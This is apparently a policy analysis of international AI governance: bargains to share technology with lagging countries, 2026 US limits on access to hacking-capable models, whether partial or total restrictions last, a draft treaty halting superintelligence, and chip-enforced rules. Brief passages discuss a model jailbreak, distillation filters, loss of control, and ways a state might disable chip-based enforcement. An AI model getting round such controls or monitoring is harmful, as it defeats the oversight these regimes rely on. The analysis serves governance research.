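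Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. After a single large payment, the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. With regular payments, the leader continues its research and pulls further ahead, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to rejoin the race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier. Each side keeps moving its plan earlier in response to the other, so they never make a deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. Stafford and Trager find that payments fail this way when discoveries are frequent but the breakthrough is far off. In other cases payments also work, and sometimes they work where sharing does not.

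### A gap neither too small nor too large

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and if the laggard is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing.

To see why, suppose in a second example that each country would be 100 better off reaching the breakthrough first than coming second. The bargain gives the laggard technology worth 25. Racing gives it technology worth 5 more than the research costs, plus a chance at the 100. The leader loses 15 in advantage by sharing. In a race, it would lose 5 to accidents and risk losing the 100.

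| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the bargain | Laggard's gain from racing | Leader's loss from sharing | Leader's loss from a race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 25 | 35 | 15 | 35 | The laggard races |
| Medium | 15% | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 | Both keep the bargain |
| Large | 5% | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | The leader won't share |

The bargain works if the laggard's chance of winning is between 10% and 20%. A leader that uses export controls to push the laggard further behind may therefore lose its own reason to share.

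Lower stakes don't necessarily make the bargain easier to reach. If the breakthrough were worth 20 instead of 100, the laggard would accept the bargain however far behind it was, but the leader would share only if the laggard had at least an even chance of winning, and a country that is behind has less than that. Stafford and Trager get the same result when they reduce the loser's cost in their example from 4 per period to 1.

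The gap doesn't always have to be moderate for the countries to avoid a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up even without a bargain. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share with a laggard that has no chance of catching up, just to stop it from experimenting. But if ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the countries will race whatever the gap.

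### Sharing without inspections

A laggard could accept the leader's technology and still do research in secret. It would have to pay for that research, it couldn't openly use what it discovered, and an accident would expose it. With the numbers in the table, secret research that costs 10 and has a 5% chance of winning the 100 loses 5 on average, so the laggard has no reason to do it, even if nobody can inspect its laboratories. Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can survive without inspections if the breakthrough is far off, or if accidents are very likely or very harmful. In other cases, the leader expects the laggard to cheat and so never offers to share.

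The leader could cheat by hiding its discoveries. If the laggard can't see them, the leader can instead promise to share one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell whether the leader is holding back or has discovered nothing new.

In each of these versions of the model, only one side cannot monitor the other. Stafford and Trager also think that, in practice, countries will often need to be able to detect cheating on a large scale. The model also has only two countries, and a bargain with one laggard does not stop a developer in a third country from publishing its weights.

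### Four things a leader could offer

The least a leader can offer is supervised use of a model whose weights it keeps. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives an argument for limiting all users to this kind of access, to keep advanced AI from rival states and malicious actors. The recipient can use the model without getting the means to build another, though it could still copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. A government that asks a foreign model to check its software can also reveal to the leader where that software is weak. The leader can withdraw supervised use within hours, as the June 2026 directive showed.

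Stafford and Trager mention supervised use as another way to compensate a laggard, but don't model it. It would probably work more like a payment than shared knowledge, because the recipient learns little about building AI. The gap between the two can therefore widen until the leader no longer needs to keep its side of the bargain.

Allies could instead get a vetted tier. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models for cyber defence, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»* reports that partners would first have to pass a formal national security check. They would gain stronger tools than the public has, but each partner adds people who could pass on their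 access. A list of partners would also let the United States cut off one country with little harm to itself, rather than shutting out every customer as it did in June. This makes the threat of withdrawal more believable and the partner more nervous.

A leader could also keep the capability and share its defensive benefits, by searching other countries' software with its own model and sending them the flaws and fixes. In Britain, two government pilots with frontier AI identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The main danger is that a list of unfixed flaws leaks to an attacker. The leader can't take back a fix it has sent, but it can stop sending new ones, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model can stop sharing discoveries. But a fix for widely used software protects everyone,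 including countries that broke the agreement, so only early warnings and help with a country's own systems can reward compliance.

In a joint project, partners contribute money, chips and staff, and get a say in what the AI does. Their staff also learn how to build it, which is the most serious leak because they keep that knowledge when they go home. A leader that pulls out may also lose any chips on its partners' territory. Joint projects therefore give the leader the least leverage, but this also means its partners have less to fear if it changes its mind.

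### Access that can be switched off

The more a country would suffer from losing access, the more influence the leader has over it, and the more reason the country has to build its own AI. Suppose access to a foreign model is worth 10 a year to a country, and a home-built model would be worth 6 after its costs. If the leader cuts off access, the country loses the 10 and another 20 from disruption. If the chance of this in any year is c, access is worth 10 − 30c on average, so the country should build its own model once c exceeds about 13%. If heavier reliance on the foreign model raises the loss from disruption to 50, the leader's threat is much stronger, but the country should start building once c exceeds about 7%.

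Twice in 2026, the US government gave its allies reason to raise their estimates of c. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond to the June directive (Key 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). Key says the disruption was minimal because Fable had been available for only a few days, but a cut-off could do far more damage once public services depend on such a model. Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that the European Union said the decision showed its need for "technological sovereignty", and that Canada's leader said it showed the risk of relying on a few American companies. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that democracies need free access to advanced AI to protect their critical infrastructure, according to a Financial Times report cited in 24 Канал's *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ*.

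French President Emmanuel Macron appealed to American self-interest, saying nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access even after it lifted the controls.

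The second reason came in September, when the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had judged them secure. The administration reversed this in October, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interprets as a softer stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

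A reward also motivates people less if they don't know how to earn or keep it. The White House's "trusted partner" programme gives companies access to the most advanced models before public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes confusion about the programme even among American firms.

### Building around the restrictions

Allies responded by seeking more access and preparing to do without it. In July, the EU already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and was negotiating for access to Mythos. It had also just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other inputs for AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it benefits if governments think this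 way.

In September Macron invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and investment, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. The following month Canada's AI minister called for like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). On 3 December eight large European companies, including the AI developer Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML, pledged to work together on AI projects. The clearest evidence that restrictions give allies a reason to build comes from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe must therefore invest where dependence is riskiest, according to Hürriyet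 Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

But this trend began before the restrictions. GZERO Media cites a CNAS estimate that state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. Independence is also expensive. Another estimate puts the cost of European sovereignty in cloud computing and AI at nearly $600 billion over ten years.

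Some European leaders have concluded that they don't need their own frontier models. mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026) reports that in September von der Leyen said Europe need not develop the leading technology to benefit from it. Mistral called this approach a strategic mistake. The projects announced in December mostly concern chips, computing capacity and industrial uses. So far, the restrictions have encouraged allies to become less dependent but have not produced a new rival at the frontier. If one appears, it may well be a joint effort. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power (an influential country other than the US and China) can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some choice.

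Allies might also bargain for more secure access by offering American developers something they need, such as Europe's industrial data and expertise. A leader has less reason to cut off an ally if it would lose these by doing so. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that staking Europe's industrial strength on integration with American developers would only deepen its dependence. Both effects are plausible, and whether the ally ends up more secure depends on which side could replace the other sooner.

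### Whether the holder will use it against them

Access doesn't remove the fear that the country holding a capability will use it against those it excludes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if AI made this easy. They doubt that AI will necessarily give one country so much power, but an adversary that expects this might attack first. They argue that restraint is in America's interest because it makes such a war less likely.

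Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a war would do the adversary 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100. It attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%. It would be trampled only if AI makes trampling possible, the United States is on track to get such AI, and the United States wants to use it in this way. If the adversary puts each of these at 60%, given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 22% and it attacks. If reassurance lowers its estimate of American hostility to 50%, the overall chance is 18% and it doesn't attack. But if the adversary is certain that the United States will get the power to trample it, reassurance has to lower that estimate to 20%.

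Spending money in advance would do little to prove that the United States is peaceful, although states often use expensive gestures to show their intentions. An aggressive United States would gain even more than a peaceful one from looking harmless, so it would spend the money too. A public promise works only if the United States would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination, and a country that dominates the world may not care much about its reputation.

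Patell and Guest therefore consider placing assets in escrow, where a third party holds them as security. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, because a loss that is enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. That country might also be able to take its chips back by force.

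The strongest assurance would make trampling impossible. Developers could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities or refuses to use them. But adversaries would have to verify this for every known model, rule out secret ones and make sure nobody had since removed the limits. Even a model with its limits intact might help invent a weapon or build a successor without those limits.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that automatically lock or destroy important American assets after an American first strike. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. They think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and they aren't sure it should.

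For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest measures that need no technical breakthrough. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could tighten its oversight of first strikes and covert action, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might reassure an adversary. Restraint by companies alone may not reassure one, since Chinese military researchers have treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power.

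All these measures are vulnerable to changes in intention. A new president may want different things, and officials who are sincere today may be tempted once they have overwhelming power. Policy can also change quickly, as it did on a small scale when the British institute lost its early access in September and regained it in October. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States could have used its brief nuclear monopoly to dominate the world but did not, and they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever first develops transformative AI.

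A promise that is only partly credible could still make a sharing bargain easier to reach. Suppose the promise leads the laggard in the table to expect that winning the race would leave it 60 better off than losing, instead of 100, while the leader still has 100 at stake. The laggard will then accept the bargain if its chance of winning is at most 33%, compared with 20% before, and the leader will still share if the laggard's chance is at least 10%.

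Patell and Guest's proposals concern only threats to a country's survival. The United States could keep such a promise and still use a restricted hacking model to spy on other governments, which is a more immediate worry for countries without access to the models of 2026.

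## Whether partial or extreme restrictions last longer

Suppose a hacking model is worth 6 to a company that wants to test its own software. If the developer lets nobody use the model, the company gains 6 by obtaining an illegal copy. If the developer offers vetted users limited access worth 4, the illegal copy adds only 2. People therefore gain more by evading a stricter rule. But a stricter rule may also make evasion easier to notice, so it isn't obvious whether partial or extreme restrictions last longer.

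### Leaving a lawful route

A partial regime has to restrain fewer parties, because those with lawful access have little reason to evade it. This reduces the enforcement burden that Sytsma expects to overwhelm regimes as costs fall. Those who comply also give up less. But lawful access only changes the behaviour of those who can get it. A criminal gang cannot pass the vetting, so an illegal copy is worth as much to it as it would be under a total ban. Each approved user is also one more person the gang can bribe or hack.

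Political scientists disagree about whether demanding agreements need more enforcement than modest ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each punishes cheating by abandoning the agreement for a time. Deeper cuts benefit both countries, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Preventing cheating on a 5% cut requires the threat of two periods of punishment. At an interest rate of 5%, even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

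A simpler example shows why. Suppose a cut of size x is worth 4x a year to each country, and a country that cheats gains an extra x² before the other reacts. With a cut of 4, cheating gains it 16, which it loses in one year without the agreement. With a cut of 12, cheating gains it 144, but it loses only 48 a year without the agreement, so the punishment has to last three years to cancel the gain.

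Scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even though violations are rarely punished. Downs and colleagues reply that governments choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose undemanding ones, which they can keep without much enforcement. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, enforcement became stricter too. A country could previously veto a judgment against itself, but the World Trade Organization authorises retaliation automatically unless every member objects or the offender makes amends.

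Some evidence counts against Downs and colleagues. The arms treaties that ended the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, although Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing. Their warning about easy treaties still applies to AI. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September may well keep it, but if it requires little beyond what they would have done anyway, their compliance will be poor evidence that they would obey a ban.

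### How many countries an agreement can hold

States can also refuse to join an agreement in the first place. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, considers N identical countries. In the simplest version of his model, a country that cooperates pays a cost c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit d, which is smaller than c. If all cooperate, each gets dN − c. If one drops out, the others can threaten to stop cooperating as well, which would leave everyone with 0. But if they carry on without it, each gets d(N − 1) − c. They will carry out the threat only if carrying on is no better than stopping, so the agreement holds only if

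d(N − 1) ≤ c.

It follows that no country's gain from full cooperation, dN − c, can exceed d.

Suppose cooperating costs a country 10 (c) and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4 (d). If three countries all cooperate, each gets 2. If one leaves, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 2. If four countries all cooperate, each gets 6. If one leaves, the other three continue because they still get 2 each, and the one that left gets 12. Every country can work this out, so the larger and more valuable agreement fails. With 200 countries and the same cost, an agreement that all of them join can hold only if it is worth no more than about 0.05 to each. Barrett concludes that the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

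VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* gives an earlier version of Barrett's prediction, that environmental treaties are either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Climate negotiations have repeatedly confirmed this. A partial AI regime could fit either description. Many countries could agree to forbid only the most reckless releases, or a few developers could withhold a great deal.

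AI may differ from Barrett's example. When one country leaves a climate treaty, the others carry on because they lose only a little of the benefit, but if one country publishes a dangerous model, the others may lose all of it. They would then have no reason to keep up their own restrictions, so their threat to stop is credible however many of them there are. The fourth country in the example would get 0 by leaving instead of 12, so it would rather stay and get 6. A large agreement could therefore hold, but only if every member fears the capability and none expects a military advantage worth more than 6.

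*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones, but that the shallow ones leave countries better off. This result comes from a model of climate policy and may not carry over to AI, where a brief lapse could have permanent effects. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the trade-off between depth and participation too simple, because depth has several dimensions. For instance, an AI agreement might strictly limit training but hardly limit the use of existing models.

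In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center doubts that even partial restrictions are worth much for long. It expects open models to match Mythos within a year and foreign customers to turn to Chinese suppliers. It also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from defence, and notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The proposed cut is evidence that Washington is neglecting defence, but not that restrictions caused the neglect. Project Glasswing restricted a model to help defenders, and the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right in that case.

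### When any activity is a violation

A total ban can be easier to police than a licensing system. Suppose 5 of 100 large training runs violate their licences. Inspectors check what each run is for and catch 4 of the violations, but they also wrongly flag 10 lawful runs, so only 4 of their 14 accusations are correct. Under a total ban, all 100 runs would be violations, so inspectors would only have to find them, and no developer could claim that its run was a permitted kind.

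The most detailed proposal for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt that might last decades. The treaty measures training by total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

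| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are low. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level of the ban. A well-funded university laboratory might own roughly sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, the sixteen would reach the monitoring threshold in a week and the ban in about two years. Scher and colleagues set the limits cautiously because, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international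 AI agreement* explains, nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs.

An Executive Council, at first made up of just the two leading countries, would govern the treaty by unanimous consent. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run on site. The treaty would allow sanctions against anyone who tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks. A country could withdraw only after 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

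Requiring unanimity could be a weakness because the Council approves short-notice inspections, and unless the rules make an exception, either leading country could block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly compensates for this by committing both countries to check on each other with their own intelligence services.

### How total the ban would be

The draft treaty's restrictions are extreme for superintelligence, which nobody would be allowed to build, but partial for AI in general. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, and the treaty makes exceptions for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The rule is simple outside those centres, where any cluster above the limit is a violation whatever it is running, but inspectors inside them would still have to distinguish forbidden training runs from lawful work on the same chips.

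Keeping the chips also makes breakout quicker. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer the more permissive version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept. A stricter ban would therefore be harder to agree on but would leave more time to respond to a violation. In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, that time shrinks as both sides install more chips.

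A limit on chips also weakens as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a single H100 could do what takes 16 today after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research into better algorithms and chips, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The ban has to cover more and more activity to keep preventing the same thing, and each extension gives more people a reason to oppose it.

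The draft could not recall weights that are already public, such as GLM-5.3's, and anyone could adapt them with less than 10^23 FLOP of post-training.

How tempted governments are to cheat on a ban depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. If all of them thought it would probably kill everyone, the ban would be strict in wording but shallow as Downs and colleagues define it, because states would be giving up something they didn't want. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not exist yet. If an alarming accident created that will, how long the treaty lasted would depend on how long the alarm did, and a halt of several decades would have to survive many changes of government.

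### A worked comparison

The usual condition for deterrence is that the expected penalty exceeds the gain from evasion. The table applies this condition to three rules, using invented figures. The penalty is 10 under each rule. The capability is worth 6, as in the example at the start of this section. The mild rule leaves a lawful route worth 4, the stricter rule leaves one worth 1, and the ban leaves none.

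| Rule | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Gain from evasion | Does compliance hold? | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rule | 30% | 3 | 2 | Yes | 6.7 |
| Stricter rule | 35% | 3.5 | 5 | No | 14.3 |
| Total ban | 70% | 7 | 6 | Yes | 8.6 |
| Total ban with weaker monitoring | 50% | 5 | 6 | No | 12 |

The stricter rule fails because it takes away most of the lawful benefit but leaves enough lawful activity to conceal evasion. The gain from evasion more than doubles, while detection improves only slightly. The total ban raises that gain a little more but doubles the chance of detection, so it holds. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the ban fails too.

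Durability therefore need not rise or fall steadily with strictness. A government that tightens a mild rule step by step toward a ban might pass through a stage in which the regime collapses, and so might a government that relaxes a ban to please its critics. But all three rules would hold if the stricter rule had a detection chance of 55%, and nobody has measured these quantities for any real AI restriction.

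The mild rule and the ban both hold by a margin of 1, but a smaller percentage drop in enforcement is enough to break the ban. The mild rule holds until its chance of detection falls by a third, and the ban only until its chance falls by a seventh. The ban is also more sensitive to governments' willingness to punish. If they punish only 80% of the violations they detect, the expected penalty falls to 2.4 for the mild rule, which still holds, and to 5.6 for the ban, which doesn't.

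### Backlash

Governments may well be less willing to enforce a strict rule, because it hurts more people who can complain. In 2026 the order that shut every customer out of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, while the developers' vetted-access tiers lasted at least seven months and grew. This is some evidence that partial restrictions last longer, but the government may only ever have meant the order to last until Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

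*Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains why a rule limiting access to US citizens would be hard to maintain. Outsiders can fake citizenship or hire an American, and the US government needs AI companies to stay in business, recruit foreigners and sell abroad. The post predicts that the government will repeatedly impose such restrictions and back down, leaving both itself and the companies weaker each time. The government's brief attempt in September to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute fits the first half of this prediction.

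In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects backlash to achieve less. In his account, the US government overreaches, critics force a partial retreat, and some of the restriction remains, so controls are already tighter when the next scare comes. The June order fits this description too. The export controls ended, but by then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its major models. If Leicht is right, restrictions can keep tightening overall even when individual strict rules don't last.

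### Held by one authority

Leicht thinks this process could end with frontier AI under the control of the US government, and that such a lockdown could be stable. Unlike a printing press, AI might help its owner stop others from developing their own, because the holder of the best system could use it to watch developers who are catching up, to speed up its own research and widen the gap, and to monitor the production and use of chips. Leicht dislikes this prospect but considers it likely and wants to soften it.

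The argument is quite strong inside the United States, where the government can command developers and they depend on its goodwill, but it is weaker abroad. The US government has no authority over Z.ai and has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China. A worldwide monopoly would need China's consent, or AI so powerful that China's consent didn't matter, and no government has shown that it has such AI. Whoever held the monopoly would also have to keep developing AI to stay ahead, which carries the accident risks that a ban on building it is meant to avoid.

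A monopoly also gives excluded countries a new reason to evade it, because they may fear what the holder will do. Suppose the holder's AI raises the chance of catching a rival's secret project to 90%. If the penalty is 10, the rival expects to lose 9 by starting one. The capability is worth only 6 to it, so it complies. Now suppose the rival also believes there is a probability q that the holder will use the monopoly to do it 40 units of harm, and that having its own system would prevent this. Evasion is then worth 6 + 40q, and the rival stops complying once q exceeds 7.5%. More powerful AI makes the holder better at catching rivals but also more frightening to them, so it does not necessarily make the monopoly last longer.

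A ban on building creates no such holder, but the first country to break it would become the sole holder, whereas a country that evades a monopoly only catches up with the existing one. Successfully breaking a ban may therefore be worth much more than 6, and every other country has to fear that a rival is secretly trying.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare two extremes, an internationally agreed halt and a US national project that races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors as low in both, since both keep the capability from most people. They rate the risks of war and loss of control as high for the national project and low for the halt, and the risk of permanent harmful rule as high for the project and medium for the halt. These ratings are the judgements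 of two MIRI researchers who favour a halt, but the higher risk of war under the national project fits Patell and Guest's argument that a rival that expects to be dominated may attack first.

### Who controls the controllers

Fable 5 was a small example of how the controller of a model can abuse its position. At first, when the model's filters flagged possible distillation, Anthropic switched users to a weaker model without telling them. The Stimson Center reports that AI researchers called this misleading, and that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch. Anthropic had competitors and a reputation to protect. A sole holder working behind government classification would have less reason to reverse such a decision, and outsiders would be less likely to find out about it.

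Leicht suggests reducing this danger by spreading control. Civilian agencies would share responsibility with the intelligence services, Congress would pass a law soon rather than leave everything to the president, and independent evaluators would test models. He hopes evaluators who are better at testing than the National Security Agency could weaken the case for moving the work inside government. He warns that once information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to decide, which gives them a reason to classify more.

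Spreading control within one country would reassure its citizens more than it would reassure its rivals. Congressional oversight protects Americans from their president, but it does less for a Chinese official who fears both Congress and the president. The weights could also leak from each additional agency or evaluator with access, so making a monopoly harder to abuse may make its weights easier to steal.

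A ban on building a dangerous capability still gives power to those who enforce it, even though nobody holds the capability itself. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good answer if superintelligence is coming soon, but it is less convincing to someone who doubts this and would compare the treaty with a narrower regime that needs much less monitoring.

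### Rules that chips enforce

Some of the monitoring could move into the chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block forbidden computations. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on the idea for the British research agency ARIA, compares two kinds of agreement that could use it. In a verification agreement, the processors only provide evidence, and states respond to cheating by other means. In a ruleset agreement, the processors enforce the rules, and accept new ones only if all or most of the participating states have signed them.

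Their model has two rival states. Lasting cooperation is worth 1 to each, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If one state defects, the other follows as soon as it finds out, and they race. Let V be the value of winning the race, k the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and w the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. Neither state gains by defecting if

V(1 − k)w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cooperation is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to 56%, and the chance of catastrophe would have to be about a third to raise it to 75%.

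If a race is dangerous enough, even certain victory isn't worth it. By the inequality, this happens when k exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is 33% if winning is worth 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/V, or 67%, which seems to be a mistake, since the two formulas agree only when V is 2. They acknowledge another problem, that a state would probably rather lose to its rival than suffer a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first example falls from 74% to 68%.

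The first defector's chance of winning depends on the type of agreement. Under verification alone, a state that detects cheating can drop the restrictions at once, so the defector's chance stays close to 50%. Under chip-enforced rules, a state might secretly find a way to switch off the enforcement on its own chips while its rival's chips remained locked. Suppose the defector's chance is 55% under verification and 85% under chip-enforced rules. With the same values as before, defecting is worth 0.74 in the first case and 1.15 in the second, so only the verification agreement is stable.

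That comparison assumes the state has already found a flaw in the chips. Without one, it would have to tamper with its chips one by one or manufacture new ones, which would give its rival time to react. With verification alone, anyone can defect, and if someone does, both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips and can start a dangerous race overnight. Chip-enforced rules should therefore break less often, but a break could be much more one-sided.

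Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone is probably more stable. They don't find it plausible at present that a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, by breaking the rules for a few hours. If it could, they would expect verification alone to be less stable. Their conclusion depends on detecting violations in near real time. If states took months to notice a violation, as they might with a secret data centre full of ordinary chips, the cheating state's lead would grow under either agreement.

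FlexHEGs could help enforce a ban on building an AI system, or limits on its training, more readily than the tiers of vetted access that developers use for hacking and biology. A chip can count the operations in a training run, but it often can't detect whether an exploit is meant for defense or theft.

Chip-enforced rules also give states new leverage over each other. In one design, each set of rules expires, and the chips lock if the states can't agree on the next set. A state could then refuse to sign until the others made concessions, especially if it had found a way to unlock its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow a minimum set of uses, enough for small clusters and for models already judged safe, though this would be technically difficult. Verification alone doesn't give any government a new way to switch off another's chips.

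Requiring several signatures protects the states that sign. A country without a signature would depend on chips whose rules others could change, much as US allies in 2026 depended on models that the US government could withdraw.

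## What nuclear, biological, chemical and cryptographic controls show

Governments restricted dangerous technologies long before AI, some much more strictly than others. For nuclear weapons, they considered international ownership, then settled for an agreement that lets five countries keep their weapons. They banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but only the chemical weapons ban came with inspectors. For encryption, the US government limited only what companies could sell abroad.

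### International ownership of the atom

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control everything needed to make them. The idea came from a panel that followed the lead of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The plan relied less on inspections than on ownership, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. If only the authority may enrich uranium (concentrate the form that a bomb needs), any national enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Under a total ban on large AI training runs, any such run would likewise be a violation.

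Baruch added penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto and wanted to ban the weapons first and set up measures to check compliance afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept controls while the Americans still had their bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some.

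The UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes can win broad support. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that this is most likely when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is already in crisis. But Baruch's plan went no further, because the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to restrain, could veto it in the Security Council.

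Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that Stalin later approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. Yet Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

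The Americans also overestimated how long their monopoly would last. In 1946 their intelligence agencies expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. A report issued five days before the first Soviet test, in August 1949, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date (Yusuf, 2009, *Predicting Proliferation*). A government has less reason to make concessions if it expects to lead for seven years rather than three.

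### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members give up the bomb and open their civilian nuclear sites to inspectors in return for help with nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that the superpowers also protected many of these countries, which reduced their need for a bomb.

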